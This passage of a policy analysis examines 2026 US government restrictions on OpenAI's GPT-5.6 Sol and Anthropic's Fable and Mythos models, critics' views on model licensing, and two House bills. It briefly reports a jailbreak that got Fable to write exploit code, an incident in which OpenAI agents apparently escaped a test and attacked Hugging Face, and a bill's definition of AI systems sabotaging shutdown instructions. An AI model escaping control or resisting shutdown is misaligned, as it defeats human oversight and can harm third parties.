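Those remarks are on the record, but two senior White House officials described the factions more fully to Politico on condition of anonymity. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays their account. They said Sacks favoured lighter rules, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them from China. Wiles and Bessent favoured a voluntary first look for the government, and Cairncross was trying to satisfy both the industry and the security agencies.

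Sacks had several arguments, all of them known through press reports of his private conversations. Besides his fear of de facto licensing, he worried that a future administration could easily make the voluntary procedure mandatory, as Kahn reported. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, adds that he told Trump the labs were already cooperating with the government, and that an order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. The worry about a future administration seems to me the best of these, since

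 a government that has testers, a threshold and a timetable already has most of what a licensing system needs.

Sacks won much of the argument over the text. A source told Axios that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause on licensing. The clause kept Hassett's idea of treating AI models like drugs out of the order. But it did not stop officials from making requests, and they made one to OpenAI about three weeks later.

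By then Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and Axios' June newsletter described Lutnick and Bessent as among the people now running AI policy. Again citing unnamed sources, it also reported that Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said on the record that the two men were working closely together. Regardless of any disagreement with Bessent, Cairncross's office was willing to ask for a restriction on GPT-5.6.

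### Trump's remarks from September to November

In a series of posts on 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was responding to technology leaders, including Altman, who had called for more government oversight (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance told reporters that technology companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

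The posts do not contradict the June security argument, which was about hackers and spies rather than machines taking over. They fit less well with the July statement. Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that the government does not leave release decisions entirely to companies.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump was more accommodating. He said that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). After Republican losses in the midterm elections, he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and seemed open to working with Democrats on them, but he did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second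 position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much he would accept.

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust".

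Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out most of what OpenAI was asking Congress for, while opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out only international controls. "Globalist" seems more likely because Trump was addressing foreign leaders, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes his remark as a rejection of global rules. If so, he had not gone back on what he told CBS eleven days earlier, and a domestic testing law was still possible.

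## Critics who wanted no approval and critics who wanted a law

Few people outside the administration liked the way it handled GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz, who supports regulating frontier AI, wrote that he had not seen anyone defend the policy. Some critics thought officials should have no power to approve or refuse a release, while others thought they should have it, as long as Congress granted it by law and a court could check its use.

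### The free-market case against approval

In early May, seven weeks before OpenAI launched Sol, two free-market think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the James Madison Institute, argued against government approval of new models. They were responding to reports that the White House might review models before release, perhaps the way the FDA reviews drugs. They were criticizing a permanent, compulsory system, so their arguments apply to the Sol preview only to the extent that it worked like one.

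In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, Turner Loesel (2026) argued that approval gives officials leverage over a company. If a lab needs their consent to earn revenue, they can ask for concessions in return. They might begin with something sensible, such as proof that the model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon. A later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example was China, which made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's politics satisfied them, which turned the registry into a licensing system.

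China's regulators face no independent courts, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen in the United States. But Loesel's worry about speech does not depend on that example. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed to Trump's executive order against "woke AI" and said he could easily imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says. Conner shared Loesel's worry but not his conclusion, and wanted the government to have the power to restrict models.

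The First Amendment might limit that power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, urged lawyers to look for cases that would establish the making, distribution and use of frontier AI as protected expression. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replied that a government unable to control how people use a model would try to stop companies from training it. Even if courts treated models as speech, they would not necessarily forbid all licensing. They have tolerated it when the standards are clear, the decision is quick, a judge can review it and the government has to justify a refusal, but the Sol preview had no published standards.

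In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Daniel Lyons (2026) argued that a certificate of safety would mislead people. He reasoned that testers can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model responds to an almost endless range of inputs, and even its developer cannot foresee every failure. This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but it is less persuasive against testing for one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, which is what worried officials about Sol. Lyons also wanted developers to police themselves using their "superior knowledge" of their own models, which is in tension with his claim that they can't predict how those models will fail.

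Lyons added that approval costs money, which OpenAI and Anthropic can afford more easily than a start-up can. He thought economists were less surprised than most people when Altman proposed licensing in 2023, because established companies often welcome rules that keep competitors out. The Sol restriction doesn't fit this pattern well, because it fell on one of the largest developers, while companies well behind the frontier could, as Mowshowitz understood it, release almost anything. The cost would matter to a start-up that reached the frontier, though a law could exempt small companies.

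On competition, Lyons warned against slowing the experimentation that had made the United States the leader in AI. Loesel recalled that Trump had scrapped Biden's reporting rule partly because he feared losing the lead to China. The strength of this argument depends on how long reviews take. Mowshowitz put the American lead at about nine months and thought the first few weeks of a review would do little harm, because companies need some of that time anyway. He worried much more about regular delays of several months. By Loesel's own account, Chinese developers also have to get their models past government reviewers, so American companies would not be the only ones waiting.

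Lyons and Loesel proposed different alternatives. Lyons pointed out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos without a government mandate. He expected lawsuits to deal with any harm that occurred and to teach the industry which practices were dangerous. But Altman said OpenAI had been planning to launch Sol openly. If Sol was as dangerous as officials believed, self-policing would not have prevented its release, and lawsuits would have come only after any attacks.

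Loesel preferred the voluntary testing that CAISI already did. Labs could share a model with the agency a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to find and prepare for threats. OpenAI already had a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI when the White House asked it to restrict Sol, so these agreements evidently don't stop officials from asking for restrictions as well.

### Ball's claim that nobody knew the rules

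Ball is harder to classify. He was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI had hired him as head of strategic futures by 19 June. A week later he published *What Should Be Done* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with a note that it did not give OpenAI's official or unofficial view. He called OpenAI his "future (but still not current)" employer.

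His new job gave him an obvious interest in the subject, but he had made the same criticism before the dispute over Sol. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes him describing the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

In his June essay, Ball argued that the June order's voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. He said officials had no standard for approving a model at least as capable as Mythos, so they would refuse every lab's request until someone wrote one. He doubted that the people in charge could write a good one soon, and said that none of the officials he knew had experience of frontier AI. Senior officials had fired a new CAISI director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within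 days of hiring him. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period since Mythos.

Thirteen days after the preview began, OpenAI released Sol to everyone, with no public standard. Ball had predicted that officials would keep refusing, which was wrong, at least for this model. Mowshowitz had expected the White House to let the models through after some delay, because holding them back would be too painful. Ball's claim about the criteria has held up better. Nobody disclosed what OpenAI changed during the talks, so another company could not have learned from the case what to do.

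Besides the commercial cost of delay, Ball feared a future in which only the federal government and a few powerful companies could use the best AI, out of the public's sight. In the podcast, he was especially worried about the June order's classified tests, because intelligence agencies could judge models the public had never heard of against standards the agencies could not disclose. A public law with clear criteria would answer a good part of this objection to secrecy and concentrated power.

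Ball thought the government's concern about catastrophic risk was legitimate, and he wanted Congress to pass national versions of the state laws that make labs publish their safety plans. Private auditors, licensed by the government, would check whether the labs followed those plans. He preferred private bodies because they could pay more than government agencies, buy computing power quickly and perhaps win acceptance abroad. National security agencies could still test models, but they would not act as the regulator.

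Ball wanted to regulate the lab rather than each model, partly because labs use powerful models internally long before the public sees them. He suggested that the government might reward certified labs with contracts or protection from lawsuits. But he said it could also require the largest labs to hold a certificate "in order to participate in the AI field". That would give the government more power than officials used over Sol, since a lab without a certificate could lose its whole business. Ball belongs in the first camp because he opposed approval of individual models, but he did not oppose every compulsory check.

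He acknowledged that the plan had an obvious weakness, since auditors would at first hold labs to rules the labs had written for themselves. He answered that nobody yet knew how to write better rules and that auditors would learn by doing the work. Mowshowitz thought the proposal was a reasonable start but called it "the least you can do".

### The case for binding review

Critics in the second camp argued that a private company should not decide alone how much danger the public has to accept. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made this argument in June about the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. It concluded that a licensing regime might be necessary, "but this is no way to do it". The department had no agreed threshold for danger and used export controls for a purpose they were not designed for. Transformer reported that Anthropic also thought the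 government should be able to block unsafe deployments, even though the order had just forced the company to withdraw two models. OpenAI's June blueprint would not have given the government that power.

In *28 June 2026*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Benedict Evans (2026) laughed at Anthropic and safety activists for objecting to restrictions after asking for them for years. But he also called the restrictions a mess, imposed by unqualified officials with no process or transparency. Mowshowitz replied that people who warned of a pandemic in January 2020 were not to blame for badly designed lockdowns in March. Wanting limits set by law is consistent with disliking limits that officials make up as they go. Mowshowitz conceded that he had welcomed the June order as better than nothing, while warning that it gave the executive branch almost unlimited leverage.

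Other critics thought the order's weakness was that it was voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), published by Just Security three days after Trump signed the order, argued that it had created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Under its terms, a reckless company could decline to take part. Three weeks later, OpenAI accepted a restriction that the order did not require. A voluntary system can therefore leave companies free to refuse without limiting what officials ask of those that cooperate.

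*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, raised the same problem ten days before the preview. It asked what would happen if testers and developers disagreed about a model's dangers, or if the tests were unfinished when the government's 30 days ran out. The order appeared to let the developer go ahead, but companies knew they might suffer for it. The institute also doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA, one of the three agencies setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

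The Brennan Center wanted Congress to fund an independent authority that would test advanced models and potentially license them. Around the time of the Sol preview, the Supreme Court made such an authority much harder to create. It ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the leaders of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Ben Rossen, whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that Congress could no longer protect the heads of an AI commission from dismissal if it had powers to license or restrict models. A president could fire a commissioner for refusing to favour a friend's company.

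Conner proposed a more limited power in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written after the administration reportedly finished the August framework. He accepted that a government may sometimes have to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. He therefore wanted Congress to consider letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. He wanted these protections to apply under any legal authority, so that officials could not avoid them by using export controls.

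Conner's main reason was the danger of favouritism. With no public rules, he wrote, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner gave no evidence that officials chose Sol's first customers for political reasons, though without published criteria an outsider would have found it very hard to tell.

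### Where the two camps part

The critics mostly agreed about what was wrong with the process. Ball, Evans and Conner complained that nobody outside the government could see the rules. Conner wanted a right to go to court because the process offered no obvious appeal, and Ball expected the courts to settle the dispute. Loesel worried about political capture, and the Brennan Center worried that developers who had donated to Trump could plead their case to him directly. A published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal would satisfy many of these complaints.

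They would not settle whether the government should ever be able to stop a release. Suppose testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, and its developer decides to release it anyway. Lyons would rely on the company's reputation and on lawsuits. Loesel would have officials use the testers' warning to prepare defences. Conner would let them restrict the model for a time, and the Brennan Center's proposed authority might refuse to license it. Ball's auditors could withdraw the developer's certificate, but that is a slow way to deal with one dangerous model.

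OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to Loesel's position, except that it would eventually make testing compulsory.

Loesel feared that officials would misuse a power to stop releases, and that later administrations would expand it. Conner also feared these officials, but he thought they had already taken the power and that Congress could still limit it. After June, Conner had the stronger argument, because the government had decided who could use Sol even without a licensing law.

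### The two bills in Congress

Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July, two weeks after Sol's general release. Lawmakers promoted both by citing a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But the incident did not inspire either bill. Ball had praised an early draft of one in June, and the text of the other is dated 13 July, the week before the incident became a talking point in Congress.

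Neither bill would require the government to approve every model. An earlier Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal was stricter on this point because it would have made developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a shutdown or a lesser step after a serious incident. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, escaping human control, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours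 and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill would not have covered the Sol preview, because officials were worried about what people might do with the model and nobody had reported a qualifying incident. It might not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack either, because that attack began inside a test and an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the definition is unclear enough that this could be disputed in an emergency.

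The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to the dispute over Sol. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It combines much of Ball's plan with a power like the one Conner wanted. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would report at least every six months on how well the company controlled catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers would face fewer duties, which partly answers Lyons' point about start-ups. Companies above a certain size would also have to register with the government before operating a frontier model. The government would have no stated power to refuse a registration, but Loesel could fairly point out that China's system also began with registration.

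Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending", so the Secretary would not have to show that an attack was about to happen.

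The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Normally the company would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new written finding. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and notify congressional committees of every order within three days. The company could challenge a final order in court. This would give Conner most of what he asked for, apart from a special power for Congress to overrule an order.

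The bill's threshold is a weak point. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. Ball had warned in his essay that such thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. A model as dangerous as Mythos could eventually be trained below the threshold and fall outside the law.

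The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and as of September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #176 Part 2* that Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, had said Trump would never establish a formal licensing regime for AI. The sponsors could reply that their bill licenses auditors and leaves most release decisions to the companies.

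If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, the Commerce Secretary could still have limited Sol to about 20 organisations, because the Act allows orders that apply to particular people or groups. The Secretary would have had to give OpenAI a preliminary reason in writing and tell Congress. But OpenAI could not have obtained ordinary court review until a final order replaced the provisional one, and the restriction lasted only thirteen days. The Secretary would not have had to publish the provisional order, though a decision to rescind it would have become public.

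The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose, as the Commerce Department had done with Anthropic. An informal request is harder to prevent. Officials could say they were acting on some lesser concern. Even if they broke the rule, the bill's remedy is to make their action unenforceable and let the developer sue. The government never tried to enforce its request to OpenAI, and OpenAI chose to comply.

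## Whether OpenAI was free to refuse

OpenAI was probably legally free to refuse, but it had good reason to fear the consequences. Nobody has pointed to a law that required it to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company described the restriction as a request. Two weeks before the preview began, however, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic after that company refused a request to withdraw a model.

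### How officials cleared the customers

OpenAI wrote publicly that its partners' participation had been "shared with" the government, while its executives spoke of feedback and Altman wrote of approval. All three descriptions could fit one procedure, in which OpenAI proposed names, officials objected to some, and OpenAI gave access to the rest. The best evidence that feedback could mean rejection is The Washington Post's report that the administration excluded a handful of foreign organisations.

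"Shared with" is therefore accurate but leaves out what officials did with the names. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* overstates the government's role by saying that it had "handpicked" the customers. According to the executives, OpenAI chose the customers and the government had something close to a veto. Nobody has reported a case in which OpenAI served a customer over an official's objection, so it is unclear whether the veto was formal.

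Much else about the procedure is unknown, including who in the government made the decisions and whether they gave reasons. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that organisations could not apply to join it. The government also had some influence over the general release. On the day the preview began, Axios reported that OpenAI said officials supported its plan to launch broadly, barring any concerns in the extra testing period. OpenAI therefore knew when the preview began that the tests could delay the wider launch.

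### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Anthropic had told the government about Fable's launch several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

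On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. One official told Axios that officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

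The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the exploit task to at least eight older or less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

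Anthropic was testing its own defence, so its results deserve some caution. But if they are right, removing Fable did little to improve security while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

The letter banned access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer. The ban took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Even a check at login would have missed people who reach the model through another company's software, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig described in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

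Transformer argued that officials knew this and used a ban on foreigners to take the model away from everyone. That is plausible, because one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That reason applies to Americans as much as to foreigners.

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex to his letter. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July.

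By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a report on Lutnick's letter relayed by the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic announced that it would give officials dedicated staff, a "significant compute allocation" and earlier access to its models.

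OpenAI's preview began on the same day that Anthropic's Mythos returned. Both companies were now offering their best models only to organisations that officials had cleared, Anthropic under a licence order and OpenAI under a request. For a hospital or bank on neither list, the order and the request would have had the same effect.

### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the regulations. To change them for a whole industry, the bureau usually publishes a rule and invites comments. It can avoid this process by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for certain transactions.

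Such letters take effect immediately, and the government does not make them public. Commerce has often sent them to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

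The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the letter. One was a regulation about military-intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other was a section of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, or why a rule about a few hostile countries should apply to citizens of every American ally.

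The regulations also apply only if there is an export. Sending technology abroad counts, and so does a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this release as an export to that person's home country, which is how Commerce could restrict Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco.

A company that receives such a letter must apply for a licence before each covered transaction. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick required the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg story *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

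The most doubtful step is treating the use of a model as an export. A user sends a question to the servers running Fable and gets back an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, stay on those servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology stays in the country.

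The bureau's past positions count against Commerce. It said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover remote access.

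Commerce could argue that using a model gives away part of the technology, because a rival lab can collect large numbers of its answers and train its own model on them. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

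Rozenshtein suggested another possible legal basis for the order. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might count as technology. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. He still thought the legal authority was plausible, if uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

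### Whether Commerce could have used the same power on GPT-5.6

Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same letter in a day. Like Anthropic, OpenAI runs its models on servers for customers around the world, so the arguments about what counts as an export would have been roughly the same. OpenAI's legal position might even have been weaker than Anthropic's. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which gave Anthropic a possible defence because Fable had been public for three days, whereas GPT-5.6 had not been disseminated before its launch.

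The lack of a known jailbreak of GPT-5.6 would not have stopped officials from sending OpenAI a similar letter, since the letter to Anthropic did not describe a jailbreak.

An export-control letter would not have let the government choose OpenAI's American customers directly. In principle, OpenAI could have launched the model for everyone it could verify as a US citizen or permanent resident, but it would have had the same problem checking nationality that Anthropic had. Commerce can then turn a ban on foreigners into a list of approved organisations by lifting the licence requirement for some organisations and keeping it for the rest, as Lutnick's annex shows.

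The letter could also have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from using the model they were building. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

A court might well have ruled for OpenAI eventually, but a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the thirteen days the restriction on Sol lasted. Anthropic called the order it received disproportionate but still obeyed it within hours. OpenAI's lawyers could have thought a similar letter unlawful and still advised the company to avoid receiving one.

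### Evidence that OpenAI was under pressure

The strongest evidence on whether OpenAI was free to refuse is the government's own account of the Anthropic case. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anyone at OpenAI who read this would have learned that the government could follow a refused request with an order.

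They could also have learned that the warning applied to them. On 13 June Axios quoted an administration official who said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, and that other models then available did not reach that level. Twelve days later, a source told Axios that the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because it was "Mythos-like".

Lutnick called Altman on 24 June. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick warned it not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Tom's Hardware described the call as a warning against releasing the model to the public without approval. The two reports differ on whether Lutnick objected to the preview or only to a public launch, and they do not corroborate each other because both relied on The Information. Axios' own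 source described Lutnick's concern more mildly.

Lutnick does not mention export controls in any of these accounts. He hardly needed to, because he had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier and its restrictions were still in force. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared the threat of such controls to a "Sword of Damocles" over every AI lab.

When Fable returned after the Anthropic dispute, Lutnick posted on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. That is also hard to reconcile with the White House's denial that companies need permission. Officials could reply that Fable was a special case because it had been under a formal order. But an AI company unsure whether it needed approval would have had reason to infer from the Commerce Secretary's post that it did.

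### Evidence that it cooperated freely

OpenAI was working with the administration on the release before Anthropic lost access to its models, according to the source in Axios. So the Anthropic order can't have started the cooperation.

It may have changed the terms, because the two conditions that surprised OpenAI, government approval of customers and a limit of about 20, appeared after 12 June. But officials were also learning more about the model in those weeks and might have become stricter anyway. The early contacts better explain why OpenAI would accept a staged release than why it accepted a government veto over its customers.

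Good contacts had not protected Anthropic either. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, pointed out that the government had reviewed Fable before its launch and disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. One lesson for OpenAI was that a lack of objections from officials before a launch offered little protection. A cautious company would therefore want their explicit agreement, even if nobody had threatened it.

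OpenAI had one good reason to expect gentler treatment than Anthropic. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to use them on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If the order was partly a punishment for that dispute, OpenAI could have refused a request at less risk. But this advantage depended on its good relations with the administration, which a refusal could have damaged.

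OpenAI's descriptions of the talks, including Altman's friendly remarks to CNBC, are weaker evidence. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* cites a person familiar with the company's thinking, who said OpenAI was unhappy about the delay but believed it was temporary. Those statements could all be sincere, but a company that needed officials' goodwill for this model and the next one would probably have said the same things in public even if they had pressured it.

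### Heath on voluntary rules

Four days before the letter to Anthropic, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath explained why a company might go along with a voluntary scheme. Writing about the June order in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, he argued that the Trump administration prefers to govern through broad executive discretion, avoiding ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, answering to the courts. In his account, it looks for points where it controls access to something valuable, such as money, goods or information, so that it can reward allies and punish enemies.

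Heath's example of a formally voluntary scheme was the Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal funding if they accepted new obligations. Officials backed the offer with threats over spending, grants and visas. Heath contrasted this with the June order, which cited no statute and made no threats. He also thought courts would quickly stop the White House if it tried to create a licensing system without a statute. In the Anthropic case, Commerce did cite a statute, though it is doubtful that the statute covers the use of a model.

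After 12 June, the June order looked more like the Compact, because companies now had both an invitation to cooperate and an example of what could happen to one that didn't. The threat could influence OpenAI even if the government didn't repeat it.

But Heath also argued that the leading labs could gain from the arrangement, because it would make them trusted partners of the state and help them keep out competitors. He added that as long as they were confident of their access to the White House, they might do better by influencing how officials used their discretion than under a comprehensive law.

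This fits OpenAI's praise for the order on 2 June better than its complaint on 26 June. OpenAI wanted to sell Sol to everyone, and a list of 20 customers prevented that. It had also just proposed a law that would limit officials' discretion. Heath's argument better explains why OpenAI complained so mildly. A company that expects to negotiate with the same officials over its next model benefits from staying on good terms with them, whether or not it is afraid.

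### What would settle the matter

When officials call the restriction voluntary, they mean that no law required it. OpenAI may still have faced consequences for refusing, and may have complied only because it feared them.

The officials are almost certainly right about the law. Section 3 of the June order did not authorise a licensing requirement, and nobody has reported an export-control letter to OpenAI. Such letters are confidential, so the lack of a public one is weaker evidence than the lack of a published regulation would be. But Anthropic announced its letter the same evening and Bloomberg published the text within four days, while OpenAI described its case as voluntary. Commerce could remove the remaining doubt by telling Congress whether it sent OpenAI any "is informed" letter about GPT-5.6.

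OpenAI probably faced a credible risk of punishment if it refused, though the evidence is circumstantial. The most useful further evidence would be notes of Lutnick's call with Altman and OpenAI's correspondence with the two White House offices that made the request. Any letter about GPT-5.6 that Commerce drafted before 26 June would show that it was ready to act. A message telling OpenAI that it could launch openly without consequences would greatly weaken the case that it was pressured. Lutnick and Altman could also testify under oath about whether anyone mentioned export controls. Even if nobody did, OpenAI's internal legal advice might show that the company expected them.

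It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have complied if it had felt free to refuse. Given its support for government testing, it would probably have agreed to delay the release by a couple of weeks. It seems much less likely that it would have let officials strike names from its customer list, since Altman said on launch day that he disliked that part.

OpenAI's release plans from before 12 June would be the best evidence. If they already included a customer list for the government to review, the Anthropic order changed little. If they instead described an open launch after a round of testing, the order probably mattered a good deal. Records of what OpenAI offered in place of the list would also help. Later testimony about motives would be less reliable, since both sides now have reasons to remember the talks as friendly.

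## How dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was

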